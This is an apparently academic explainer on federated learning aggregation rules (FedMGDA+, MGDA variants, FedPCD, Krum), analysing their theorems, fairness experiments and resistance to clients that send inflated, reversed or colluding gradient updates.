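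A model with one parameter shows why sampling is the harder problem. Let two clients have the losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². At w = 0 their gradients are −1 and 1, so vₜ is zero. If the server samples one client per round, v̂ₜ is either −1 or 1, and σₜ is 1. Throughout the interval from −1 to 1, vₜ is zero and σₜ is at least 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. Yet training has not failed, because every model in that interval is Pareto stationary and small steps never leave it, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that σₜ may not diminish at all, depending on how few clients the server samples and how much they differ.

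The first version of *Federated Learning Meets Multi-Objective Optimization*, which Hu and colleagues posted in June 2020, had no theorem for several local steps. They only expected the method to optimise some related problem in that case. The 2022 journal version adds a theorem, and the 2023 revision of the preprint keeps it. The theorem allows any number k of local steps but requires exact gradients. With a local step size of η′, an update differs from the gradient by at most η′(k − 1)M, so η′ must shrink to zero along with η. The computed weights must also approach those that exact gradients would give. Hu and colleagues say one way to ensure this is to let ε shrink to zero, but that turns the rule into an average with preset weights. No version has a theorem for several noisy local steps, which federated systems usually use.

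The remaining theorem gives a convergence rate for convex losses, again with one local step. It assumes that in every round at least one participant has both a strongly convex loss (one that curves upward at least as much as a fixed quadratic function) and a weight above some positive constant. With ηₜ = 2/(c(t + 2)), the expected squared distance from the model to the nearest Pareto stationary model is at most 4M²/(c²(t + 3)), where c measures the curvature.

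The proof takes for granted that moving to the nearest Pareto stationary model raises no client's loss. This is true if each loss is a quadratic with the same curvature in every direction, but not for convex losses in general. For example, if f₁ = x² + y² and f₂ = (x − 1)² + 4(y − 1)², the nearest Pareto stationary model to (0.436, 0.9) is (0.5, 0.8), and moving there raises f₂ from 0.36 to 0.41. The theorem therefore needs this property as a further assumption.

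Hu and colleagues also softened a claim about fairness in the later versions. In 2020, they wrote that Pareto optimality and stationarity mean "we are not allowed to" improve some users by sacrificing others. They later changed "not allowed to" to "discouraged from".

### Accuracy across clients

For their main fairness experiment, Hu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 500 shards and gave five to each of 100 clients. Each client therefore had images from at most five of the ten classes, with 400 for training and 50 for testing. Ten clients took part in each round. In one set of runs, clients trained on batches of 10 images, taking 40 local steps per round, for 2,000 rounds. In another, they took one step per round on all 400 images, for 3,000 rounds.

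One of the comparison methods was q-FedAvg, which Li, Sanjabi and colleagues introduced in 2020 as a compromise between the average loss and the worst loss. It weights each client's gradient by that client's loss raised to the power q. A q of zero gives the ordinary average, and larger values shift weight toward the clients with the highest losses.

The table gives the mean test accuracy across clients, the spread (the standard deviation across clients) and the accuracy of the worst 5% of clients. All figures are percentages averaged over four runs. Each method uses the settings that gave it the best mean accuracy.

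| Method | Mean, batches of 10 | Spread | Worst 5% | Mean, full batch | Spread | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.1 | 13.6 | 45.5 | 66.3 | 16.9 | 34.5 |
| FedAvg on scaled updates | 70.6 | 14.2 | 43.5 | 69.5 | 13.3 | 44.5 |
| q-FedAvg | 71.0 | 13.0 | 46.0 | 70.5 | 13.3 | 45.0 |
| FedMGDA | 67.6 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 68.6 | 15.6 | 38.4 |
| FedMGDA+ | 71.2 | 13.7 | 44.5 | 70.8 | 12.3 | 47.0 |

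With small batches, FedMGDA+ has the highest mean accuracy, but its lead over q-FedAvg is well within the variation between runs, and q-FedAvg does better on both fairness measures. With full batches, where each update is an exact gradient, FedMGDA+ leads on all three measures. Most of its advantage over FedAvg comes from scaling the updates. Averaging the scaled updates gains 3.2 of the 4.5 points in mean accuracy and 10 of the 12.5 points for the worst 5%, and choosing the weights adds the rest.

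FedMGDA without scaling is the least fair method in the small-batch runs, although it isn't designed to sacrifice any client's performance. Its worst 5% of clients reach 23% accuracy, about half the figure for FedAvg.

The results are less favourable to FedMGDA+ when 20 clients take part per round. With small batches, the FedMGDA+ setting with the best mean reached 70.6%, against 69.8% for FedAvg, but its worst 5% of clients reached only 36%, against 47% for FedAvg. Tuning may also have helped FedMGDA+. Hu and colleagues list 28 combinations of four server step sizes and seven decay rates for it, while FedAvg has no such settings.

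They also measured fairness during training, as the share of participants in each round whose training loss did not rise. This share was consistently higher for FedMGDA+ than for the other methods. With batches of 10 it stayed below 100%, which they attribute to noise in the updates. With full batches it approached 100% as the step size shrank. This matches the theory, whose guarantee requires exact gradients and small steps.

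The revised versions add two datasets that divide naturally into clients. Federated EMNIST contains handwritten characters from 3,406 clients, grouped by writer. With full batches, FedMGDA+ reached a mean accuracy of 87.6% and FedAvg 85.0%, but averaging the scaled updates also gave 87.6%, with almost the same spread. With batches of 20, FedAvg reached 87.5% and FedMGDA+ 87.2%. On Shakespeare's plays, where 31 speaking roles served as clients and all took part in every round, FedMGDA+ did worse than FedAvg at predicting the next character of text. Its best mean accuracy was 44.9%, with a spread of 8.4 points, compared with 47.2% and 6.2 points for FedAvg. The evidence that choosing the weights improves fairness therefore comes mainly from the artificial split of CIFAR-10.

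### Clients that inflate their losses

Hu and colleagues tested robustness with a single malicious client that takes part in every round and exaggerates its loss by adding a constant to it or multiplying it.

They tested added constants on Adult, a set of census records used to predict income. One client held the records of 413 people with doctorates, and the other held the remaining 32,148. The doctorate client added the constant. The worst that this attack could do was make the server ignore the other client, so they also trained a model on the doctorate client's data alone, which scored 81.05%. Each result is an average over five runs of 500 rounds:

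| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Largest constant added | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic federated learning | 83.26% | 1 | 81.86% |
| q-FedAvg, q = 5 | 83.26% | 10,000 | 81.07% |
| q-FedAvg, q = 2 | 83.30% | 10,000 | 82.50% |
| q-FedAvg, q = 0.1 | 83.44% | 10,000 | 83.36% |
| FedMGDA+ | 83.24% | any | 83.24% |

The constants differ in scale because agnostic federated learning uses a client's average loss per example, while q-FedAvg uses the total loss. Both methods use the value of a client's loss to set its weight, so a client can gain influence by reporting a higher loss. At q = 5, the attack did almost the maximum possible damage.

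But that damage was small, since only about two percentage points separate the best result from the worst possible one. The attacker didn't benefit either. Under agnostic federated learning, accuracy on the doctorate client's own data fell from 77.90% to 74.25%, because 413 records are too few to train on alone.

FedMGDA+ is immune to a constant C added to a client's loss, because fᵢ + C has the same gradient as fᵢ and the constant never reaches the server. FedAvg is immune for the same reason, and Hu and colleagues explain in the later versions that this is why they left it out of the comparison. The experiment therefore shows an advantage over methods that weight clients by their losses, but not over a plain average.

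For the multiplication attack, they returned to CIFAR-10, with 20 of the 100 clients participating in each round. The malicious client multiplied its loss by five, making its gradient five times as long. If the 20 updates would otherwise be equally long, this raises the client's share of a plain average from 5% to about 21%. After 1,500 rounds, every method that did not scale its updates had lost accuracy, q-FedAvg the most. FedMGDA+ did slightly better than it had without the attack, which surprised Hu and colleagues.

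If a client multiplies its loss and takes one local step, scaling its update removes the effect completely. With several local steps it may not, because multiplying the loss by five is equivalent to training with a local step size five times as large. The client can then end up at different parameters and send an update that differs in direction as well as length. This may explain the small improvement, or the improvement may be chance. Either way, the protection comes from scaling rather than from the shortest vector, since FedAvg on scaled updates also resisted the attack.

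Both attacks start from an honest gradient and change at most its length. The hostile client in the six-client example instead sends (−1, 0), which opposes the majority. This vector already has length one, so step 3 leaves it unchanged. The weight cap is the only feature of FedMGDA+ that limits what such a client can do, and Hu and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker. Hu, Ho and Yu later designed a variant called capped MGDA and reported that it was robust in adversarial federated learning.

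## How one client can stall the common descent direction

The hostile client in the six-client example sends (−1, 0), the negative of client 1's gradient. The average of these two vectors is zero, so the convex hull of the six vectors contains the origin. The shortest vector in the hull is therefore zero, and MGDA takes no step. If the attacker sends a reversed gradient every round, the model never changes.

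Scaling the updates to length one doesn't help, because changing the vectors' lengths doesn't change whether their convex hull contains the origin. If some weighted average of the vectors is zero, rescaling one of them only changes the weights that produce zero. The hostile client could send (−0.01, 0) or (−100, 0) with the same result.

The step is zero whenever the hostile vector points opposite to some weighted average of the honest gradients. In the example, those averages cover an arc of about 101 degrees, from g₃ round to g₅, so the attacker doesn't need to aim precisely and could use more than a quarter of all directions. With 100 clients and a million parameters, the averages cover a vanishingly small share of the possible directions, so the attacker has to know something about the honest gradients. It could compute a gradient on data like another client's and reverse its sign, although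 the two vectors would then cancel only approximately.

### Protection as a veto

MGDA is working as designed here. The server cannot distinguish a client that sends (−1, 0) from one whose loss rises whenever client 1's falls. No step would lower both losses, and MGDA does not take steps that raise any client's loss, so it cannot move along that axis. Any client, including a hostile one, can therefore block a step that would help the others.

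MGDA gives a single client more power to block training than is necessary. The rule maximises the smallest gain across clients, and when two clients directly oppose each other, that gain cannot exceed zero, so training stops for everyone. Suppose three clients send (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). A step along (0, 1) would help the third client and, to first order, leave the other two unaffected. MGDA takes no step, whereas UPGrad moves along (0, 1) because it requires only that no client's inner product with the update be negative.

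A better-informed attacker can stall UPGrad too. Suppose it sends −Σgᵢ, the negative of the sum of the honest gradients, and the server picks a direction d that conflicts with no submitted vector. Then ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ ≥ 0 for every honest client, and −Σ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ ≥ 0. Both can hold only if every ⟨gᵢ, d⟩ is zero, so no non-conflicting rule can give any honest client a first-order gain, however many parameters the model has. Any positive multiple of −Σgᵢ also works, so rescaling the submitted vectors does not prevent the attack. The attacker must know the other clients' updates, as Blanchard and colleagues assume a Byzantine client does.

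A stall does less damage than an average controlled by an attacker, since the model keeps its current accuracy. Sampling clients also limits the damage. If one client in 100 is hostile and the server samples ten per round, nine rounds in ten proceed normally. If ten in 100 are hostile, only about a third of rounds do.

### The flipped-gradient experiment

Hu, Ho and Yu tested a reversed gradient on CIFAR-10 in 2026. They sorted the images by class, cut them into 250 shards of 200, and gave ten shards to each of ten clients, so each had 2,000 images and an uneven mix of classes. The first client, for example, had no images from three of the ten classes. The clients computed gradients over all their data, and the server used a step size of 0.01 for 1,000 epochs. In each epoch, an attacker picked one client at random and submitted the reverse of its gradient, plus Gaussian noise with a standard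 deviation of 0.01 per parameter.

The noise keeps the two vectors from cancelling exactly, but their midpoint is only half the noise vector. Because this midpoint lies in the hull, MGDA's direction can be no longer than half the noise. Hu, Ho and Yu report that MGDA gave each of the two opposed vectors a weight near one half and that its steps became much shorter. The table gives the mean test accuracy of the ten clients at the end of training.

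| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline without an attacker | 54.1% |
| MGDA | 21.1% |
| Nash-MTL | 43.3% |
| UPGrad | 51.1% |
| DualProj | 51.5% |
| Capped MGDA, cap 0.1 | 51.5% |

Nash-MTL maximises the product of the clients' gains, and DualProj replaces the plain average with the nearest direction that conflicts with no client. The experiment used versions of Nash-MTL, UPGrad and DualProj that rescale the direction to lie in the convex hull.

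UPGrad and DualProj did well because this attacker blocks little more than one direction at a time. In a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, both rules can move almost at right angles to the opposed pair of gradients and still help the other clients. The attacker also picks a new victim each epoch, so it obstructs any one client only about a tenth of the time. An attacker that sent −Σgᵢ would stop both rules, but the experiment didn't include one.

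### Capping the weights

Hu, Ho and Yu propose capped MGDA as a remedy. It minimises ‖Σλᵢgᵢ‖² as before, but caps each weight λᵢ at C. They derive it from conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the losses in the worst cases rather than using only the single worst. MGDA maximises the smallest gain minus a penalty on the direction's length, and capped MGDA replaces the smallest gain with the average of the lowest few.

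The cap comes from averaging the k lowest gains, which gives the smallest weighted average of all the gains in which no weight exceeds 1/k. Swapping the minimum and the maximum, as in the derivation of MGDA, turns the problem of maximizing this average into finding the shortest weighted average of the client updates with no weight above C = 1/k. A cap of 0.3 corresponds to averaging the lowest three and a third gains.

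In the six-client example, capping the weights at 0.3 gives the hostile client and client 4 a weight of 0.3 each. Client 3 gets 0.22 and client 5 gets 0.18. The resulting direction is about (0.16, 0.13). The table shows how much each honest client's loss falls per unit step. In the last column, the capped direction has the same length as the plain average.

| Client | Average of all six | Capped MGDA | Capped MGDA, lengthened |
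|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 5 (rare data) | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

All five honest clients now gain, and any cap below about 0.44 would prevent the stall. At the same step size, though, each gains more from the plain average. Capped MGDA favours client 5 only after the server lengthens the step.

The flipped-gradient experiment also doesn't show whether capped MGDA does better than a plain average, because the published results don't include one. With ten honest vectors and one hostile one, equal weights would be 0.091, so a cap of 0.1 makes the rule nearly a plain average. Hu, Ho and Yu also found that accuracy rose steadily as they lowered the cap, which moves the rule further toward averaging. The constrained search did matter at a looser cap of 0.2, where capped MGDA did better than ordinary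 MGDA with its weights clipped afterwards. Without an attacker, MGDA and capped MGDA performed about equally well.

Unlike the cap, the two-sided bound in FedMGDA+ also keeps each weight from falling too far below its preset value. In the example, equal preset weights and ε ≈ 0.133 put every weight between 0.03 and 0.3, and FedMGDA+ then moves along about (0.17, 0.17). More importantly, FedMGDA+ also scales the updates. Capped MGDA doesn't, so a hostile client can stall it at any cap by sending −Σgᵢ, the negative sum of the honest gradients. Equal weights always satisfy the cap, and they make the weighted sum of all the vectors zero. In the example, the hostile vector is (−3.8, −1), almost four times as long as any honest gradient, so a limit on length would catch it.

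A limit on length isn't enough by itself when there are several attackers. If each client's weight is capped at 0.3, two clients that each send (−1, 0) can hold a combined weight of up to 0.6, and training stalls again. Lowering the cap would help, but it can't go below the weight each client would have if all were weighted equally.

Like the weight limits in FedMGDA+, a cap removes the guarantee that no participant loses. In Hu, Ho and Yu's experiment, smaller caps produced steps that conflicted more strongly with the worst-placed client. The cap cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest client with unusual data, so it limits both.

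Capped MGDA also has no proof of Byzantine resilience. Its convergence theorem assumes that every submitted vector is the gradient of a genuine loss, so the point it converges to may be Pareto stationary partly because of the attacker's vector. Krum instead handles the same attacker by measuring the distance between the attacker's vector and the others.

### Stalling with honest clients

Honest clients can stop MGDA in the same way. If the client that sends (−1, 0) has real data that favour the opposite change to the model, the server receives the same six vectors and again takes no step. The model is then truly Pareto stationary, but this may be a poor place to stop, because a third client's loss could still be reduced without raising, to first order, the losses of the two that disagree.

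In one benchmark, Hu, Ho and Yu trained a network on the Adult census records to minimize prediction loss and two measures of unequal treatment between groups. Both MGDA and DualProj approached Pareto stationarity, but DualProj did better on all three test measures. Its accuracy was 79.0%, against 75.7% for MGDA, and its gaps between groups were 54.0 and 6.2 points, against 61.0 and 7.6. This suggests that stationarity is a poor guide to a model's quality, although the experiment was designed to check convergence, not to rank the rules.

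A client that has finished learning can also stall the shared model's training, because its gradient approaches zero. Pan, Wang and colleagues tested an extreme case in *FedMDFG* (2023), with ten clients that each held one class of CIFAR-10. They trained the model on one client alone for 50 epochs, until its training loss was almost zero, and then let the other nine join. After 3,000 rounds, FedMGDA+ still had a mean accuracy of 10.0%, the same as before the others joined, while FedAvg had reached 32.5%. Scaling should correct for a short gradient, but it can't give a direction to one that is exactly zero. The paper doesn't report how short the first client's gradient became, so the cause could be either an exact zero or a direction made up mostly of rounding error and noise.

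Noise causes a different problem because it biases the direction. *Federated Multi-Objective Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves convergence for a federated version of MGDA that allows several noisy local steps, the case the FedMGDA+ theorems leave out. Over T rounds, the squared length of the direction falls as O(1/T) with exact gradients and O(1/√T) with noisy ones. The result for noisy gradients requires an added assumption that extends the usual smoothness condition to gradients computed on random batches.

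Yang and colleagues' method also separates clients from objectives. If several clients share an objective, the server first averages their updates, then looks for the shortest vector among the objectives' averages. Averaging reduces noise and takes the veto away from individual clients that behave normally. However, a hostile client can still control its group's average by sending a long enough vector, which lets it use the group's veto.

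Having more clients than parameters, which Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues blamed for stalls, is less of a danger. The five honest clients don't stall a model with two parameters, because their gradients all have a positive inner product with (1, 1). The gradients therefore lie on one side of a line through the origin, and no weighted average of them can be zero. A stall requires the gradients to surround the origin, which they do once the hostile client adds (−1, 0).

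J. G. Wendel showed in 1962 that the chance of randomly directed vectors surrounding the origin reaches one half only when there are twice as many vectors as dimensions. A neural network has far more parameters than a training round has clients, so random gradients would be unlikely to surround the origin. Clients training the same model usually have something in common, which makes this even less likely. A stall is therefore more likely to result from strong disagreement between a few clients than from the number of clients in the round.

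### What later methods change

Several later methods still use a common descent direction but change which one the server chooses. *AdaFed* (Mohajer Hamidi and Yang, 2024) is designed to make clients with higher losses improve faster. It goes through the gradients in order and removes from each the part that lies along the earlier ones, so the resulting vectors are orthogonal. It then rescales them using the clients' reported losses and uses a simple formula to find the shortest vector in their convex hull. Each client improves at a rate proportional to its loss raised to a power γ, so at γ = 1 a client with twice the loss improves twice as fast.

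On a CIFAR-10 split with two shards for each of 100 clients, AdaFed reached a mean accuracy of 46.4%, against 45.3% for FedMGDA+ and 46.9% for FedAvg. Its worst 5% of clients reached 31.1%, against 24.0% for FedMGDA+ and 19.8% for FedAvg. AdaFed achieves this by relying on the losses that clients report, a weakness that FedMGDA+ was meant to remove. A client that reports ten times its true loss receives 10^γ times the gain. AdaFed also requires linearly independent gradients, which Mohajer Hamidi and Yang justify on the grounds that models have many more parameters than there are clients. An attacker can break that assumption by sending the reverse of another client's gradient. When AdaFed removes the part of the reversed gradient that lies along the original, nothing is left, and the formula for the weights divides by zero.

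FedMDFG and its successor FedLF also use reported losses, but to make them more equal. *FedLF* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the aim with two clients whose losses fall from 4 and 5 to 1 and 4, which widens the gap between them from 1 to 3. Both methods therefore add an objective that measures how far the losses are from being equal, and include its gradient when computing the shortest vector. FedMDFG uses this objective only when the losses are too uneven or a client has fallen behind its own earlier record. It also has clients test several step sizes and report the resulting losses before the server chooses one.

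FedMDFG defends against two simple attacks by dropping any client that sends a zero vector and rescaling the remaining gradients to their average length. Pan, Wang and colleagues tested these defences on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten of them hostile, all taking part in every round.

| Method | No attack | Random vectors | Gradients enlarged 100 times | Zero vectors |
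|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.9% | 35.4% | 10.3% | 54.6% |
| FedMGDA+ | 71.4% | 67.4% | 71.4% | 10.3% |
| FedMDFG | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.6% | 86.6% |

Enlarged gradients don't affect FedMGDA+, as its scaling step implies, but zero vectors reduce its accuracy to chance. None of these attackers reverses a gradient. Rescaling wouldn't stop an attacker that did, and neither would the fairness objective, which only adds another vector to the hull. FedMDFG's published algorithm ends training when the direction is zero, so an exact reversal in a single round would be enough to end it.

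FedLF applies MGDA separately to each layer of the network, so that no client loses out in any layer. This stricter condition makes stalls more common. If each of the two parameters in the tilted example were its own layer, the clients' gradients would conflict in both layers, and neither parameter would move. FedLF merges a stalled layer with a neighbour and tries again, which in this example means searching over the whole model. Pan, Li and colleagues attribute stalled layers to having fewer parameters than clients, much as Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues did for whole models. Having fewer parameters than clients isn't sufficient for a stall, but this mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, which checks directly for a zero direction. A reversed gradient opposes its original in every layer, so merging layers can't remove the conflict.

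*FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) starts from the FedAvg direction and scales it and every client's update to length one. It then looks for the direction closest to the FedAvg one whose inner product with each client's update is at least a small number τ. If the average already meets this condition, the server uses it unchanged. With τ = 0, the method is essentially DualProj applied to scaled vectors. In the tilted example with τ = 0.1, the corrected step is about (0.58, 0.37). Client 5's loss falls by 0.08 per unit step, whereas the plain average would raise it by 0.13, and the other four clients' losses still fall by between 0.47 and 0.66.

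Irshaid and colleagues report that FedPCD reached 71.9% mean accuracy and 52.9% for the worst tenth of clients on a very uneven Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 (α = 0.01) with five of 100 clients per round. FedLF reached 65.6% and 38.6%, FedAvg 48.1% and 18.7%, and FedMGDA+ 39.4% and 16.1%. The comparison may understate FedMGDA+'s accuracy. Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues found that it depends heavily on the decay of the server step size, but Irshaid and colleagues list a search only over the method's weight limit.

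Most of FedPCD's advantage comes from the server's memory, which stores each client's latest update for ten rounds so that the method can protect those clients along with the current participants. With ten clients per round on the same split, removing this memory cut mean accuracy from 74.8% to 59.3%, only slightly above FedAvg's 57.5%, and left the worst tenth of clients no better off than under FedAvg. FedLF also stores updates from absent clients, but FedMGDA+ does not, so part of FedMGDA+'s deficit may come from its lack of memory rather than from how it chooses weights.

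A server that remembers past updates also prolongs a veto. If the server samples ten of 100 clients per round, a lone attacker takes part in a tenth of the rounds, but a server that keeps each update for ten more rounds would have to satisfy the attacker in about 69% of them. Irshaid and colleagues tested no attacks. They point out that two exactly opposite updates can't both have a positive inner product with the same direction, and their convergence theorem assumes that such updates never occur together. When they do, FedPCD's optimisation problem has no solution, and the published algorithm doesn't specify what the server should do.

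## How Krum selects a single update

A reversed gradient can stall MGDA because the server combines it with the gradient it opposes. Krum avoids this by using one submitted vector as the whole step. A hostile vector can therefore do harm only if the server picks it or it changes which honest vector the server picks. Blanchard and colleagues named the rule after Krum, a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.

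### Why the most central update is not a safe choice

Blanchard and colleagues point out that an obvious rule, picking the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, withstands one attacker but not two.

Two attackers can defeat a rule that picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all n updates. For any vector u, that sum equals n times the squared distance from u to the mean of the updates, plus an amount that doesn't depend on u. The rule therefore picks the update nearest the mean, and attackers can shift the mean wherever they like. One sends a remote vector that moves the mean away from the honest updates, and the other sends a vector equal to the resulting mean.

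The five honest gradients from the earlier example sum to (3.8, 1). Two attackers who want the server to output (−1, 0) can send (−9.8, −1) and (−1, 0). The seven vectors then sum to (−7, 0), so their mean is (−1, 0). The server picks the second attacker's vector because it lies exactly on the mean. A lone attacker can't do this, because its vector equals the mean of all the updates only if it equals the mean of the honest ones.

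Blanchard and colleagues also considered a rule that examines every group of n − f updates and keeps the most compact one, measured by the largest distance between any two members. Remote vectors have much less influence on this rule, but the number of groups grows exponentially. With 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups. Krum avoids both problems by adding up each update's distances to other updates, as the first rule does, but only to its nearest neighbours.

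### The Krum score

Given n updates, of which at most f are hostile, the server does the following:

1. It computes the squared distance ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² between every pair of updates.
2. For each update uᵢ, it finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it.
3. It adds up the squared distances from uᵢ to those neighbours. The total is the Krum score of uᵢ.
4. It outputs the update with the lowest score. If several tie, it takes the one from the client with the lowest number.

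In the six-client example, n = 6 and f = 1, so each score is computed from three neighbours. The table gives the squared distances and the resulting scores.

| Client | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 | To 5 | To 6 | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.04 | – | 0.16 | 0.08 | 1.64 | 4.04 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.08 | 2.44 | 4.04 | 0.28 |
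| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | – | 1.64 | 3.24 | 0.20 |
| 5 (rare data) | 2.00 | 1.64 | 2.44 | 1.64 | – | 2.00 | 5.28 |
| 6 (hostile) | 4.00 | 4.04 | 4.04 | 3.24 | 2.00 | – | 9.24 |

Krum outputs g₁ = (1, 0). Per unit step, the losses of clients 1 to 3 fall by 1 and that of client 4 falls by 0.8. MGDA takes no step on the same six vectors. Client 6's hostile vector does not affect Krum's result, because clients 1 to 4 are one another's nearest neighbours and their scores would be the same if client 6 sent (−100, 0). Client 5 is honest, but its vector has no effect either, and it gains nothing from the step.

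Krum also withstands the two colluding attackers. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score again uses three neighbours, so the scores of clients 1 to 4 don't change. The attacker at (−1, 0) scores 9.24 and the distant attacker scores about 292.

Most of Krum's computation goes into the distances between updates. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and each distance involves d parameters, so this takes on the order of n²d operations, roughly the same as computing MGDA's matrix of inner products. A server that already has that matrix G can calculate the distances from its entries, because ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ.

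### How many neighbours to count

The number of neighbours used in each score, n − f − 2, must be small enough that distant hostile vectors cannot inflate the scores of honest updates. Each honest update has at least n − f − 1 other honest updates to be compared with, which is one more than the score requires.

The number of neighbours counted must also be large enough that hostile clients cannot get low scores just by sending matching updates. If f hostile clients all send the same vector, each has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero. When n is 2f + 1 or less, the score counts at most f − 1 neighbours, so every hostile update scores zero and one of them is likely to be selected. Blanchard and colleagues require n > 2f + 2, which guarantees that the neighbours counted for each update include at least one honest one. A server with 20 clients can therefore tolerate at most eight attackers.

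They left open whether this limit was necessary. The server can avoid it by counting one more neighbour. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses a version that counts n − f − 1 neighbours and tolerates any f below n/2. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) analyse a version with the same n/2 limit, and note that no method can guarantee a good model once half the clients are hostile.

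Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, count each update among its own n − f nearest points, which leaves n − f − 1 others. They describe this version as the same as the original rule, but it can select a different update. In the six-client example, a fourth neighbour brings client 5 into the scores of clients 1 to 4, which become 2.12, 1.92, 2.72 and 1.84. The rule now selects client 4, whose gradient is (0.8, 0).

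Both versions need a value for f, which the server cannot observe. A reviewer of Blanchard and colleagues' conference paper asked how anyone should know it. Setting f too high weakens the guarantee described below and raises the number of clients required, because the rule needs more than 2f + 2 of them. Setting it too low is dangerous once the true number of attackers exceeds f + 1. Each honest update then has fewer honest neighbours than its score counts, so the score must include hostile vectors.

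### What Byzantine resilience means

Blanchard and colleagues first define what a rule has to achieve, then prove that Krum achieves it. Write g for the true gradient of the loss that training is meant to reduce. As before, honest updates are independent draws from one distribution with mean g, and hostile vectors can be anything. An aggregation rule F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0° and below 90°, if it meets two conditions whichever f clients are hostile:

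- The average output makes progress: ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0.
- For r = 2, 3 and 4, the average of ‖F‖ʳ is no larger than a fixed combination of the corresponding averages for honest updates.

The first condition compares Krum's average step with a step along the true gradient. If α is 30°, Krum's average step reduces the loss at least half as much as the true gradient step, to first order. The average is over the randomness in the honest updates, so a single round can still make the model worse. The second condition prevents rare but enormous outputs, which could undo many rounds of progress.

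The first condition holds if the distance between the average output E F and g is at most some r < ‖g‖. The inner product ⟨E F, g⟩ is then at least ‖g‖² − r‖g‖, which is the required inequality with sin α = r/‖g‖.

### Why a hostile update can win only by resembling honest ones

Let ν be the typical distance between an honest update and g, defined by ν² = E‖u − g‖². The squared distance between two independent honest updates then averages 2ν².

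An honest update's score is the sum of its n − f − 2 smallest squared distances to other updates, so it can't exceed the sum of its squared distances to any n − f − 2 other honest updates. That sum averages 2(n − f − 2)ν², whatever the attackers send. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so the same limit applies to the selected update's score, even if that update is hostile.

The winner's score is spread over n − f − 2 neighbours, of which at most f are hostile and at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. Dropping the hostile ones can only make the sum smaller. The average squared distance from the winner to its honest neighbours is therefore, in expectation, at most

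2ν²(n − f − 2)/(n − 2f − 2).

With n = 20 and f = 4, this is 2.8ν², not much more than the 2ν² between two honest updates. The honest neighbours are near g, so the winner must be too. Combining the two distances gives an expected squared distance from the winner to g of at most 8.8ν², or a typical distance of about 3ν. An attacker can still win, but only by sending a vector about as close to honest updates as they are to one another.

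### The noise condition

A distance of a few ν is harmless if the gradient is much longer than that, but if the gradient is shorter, the chosen vector could point the opposite way. Blanchard and colleagues' theorem therefore limits the noise relative to the gradient's length. It still assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on g, and it also requires n > 2f + 2 and η(n, f)·ν < ‖g‖.

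Under these assumptions, Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient with sin α = η(n, f)·ν/‖g‖. The factor η(n, f), which has nothing to do with the step size η, is

η(n, f) = √( 2[ n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2) ] ).

With 20 clients, η is about 6.5 for one attacker, 9.5 for four and 28 for eight. So with four attackers, the typical honest update's distance from g has to be less than about a tenth of the gradient's length. Blanchard and colleagues write ν as √d·σ, where σ² is the average variance per parameter. η doesn't depend on d, but the noise and the gradient's length both add up over all the parameters.

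The factor is larger than the 3 obtained above because their proof bounds the error separately for each client that Krum might select and then adds up the bounds. The proof also assumes that the average of the selected client's honest neighbours is centred on g, which need not be true, since attackers can influence which honest updates become neighbours. The argument above doesn't rely on that assumption and gives a smaller bound for every permitted n when there is at least one attacker, so their condition is still sufficient.

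When f is a fixed share of n, η grows in proportion to n. Blanchard and colleagues asked whether this growth could be avoided, and Allouah and colleagues showed that it can, for the version that tolerates any f below n/2. The squared distance between the output and the mean of the honest updates is at most 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) times the honest spread, which is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. For n = 20 and f = 4, the multiple is 8, compared with an η² of 91, and it stays at 8 if n and f both double.

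The assumption that all honest updates come from one distribution matters as much as the noise limit. In the six-client example without client 5, the other four honest gradients are typically 0.17 from their mean. If we treat this spread as the noise, it is below the limit of 0.22 that the theorem sets for n = 5 and f = 1. Including client 5 raises the distance to 0.57, while the limit for n = 6 falls to 0.19. Krum still rejects the attacker, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

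### Why the condition fails as training succeeds

Training is meant to shrink the gradient, but the noise from small batches usually doesn't vanish with it, so η(n, f)·ν eventually exceeds ‖g‖. *Fall of Empires* (2019) points out that the condition η(n, f)·ν < ‖g‖ becomes less likely to hold as training converges better.

Larger batches help because averaging over b examples divides ν by √b. Suppose that, early in training, the noise from a single example is as large as the gradient. With n = 20 and f = 4, each client then needs a batch of at least 92 examples. Once the gradient shrinks to half that length, the batch must have about 365 examples, and at a tenth, more than 9,000. The clients in the CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier had only 400 or 500 training images each.

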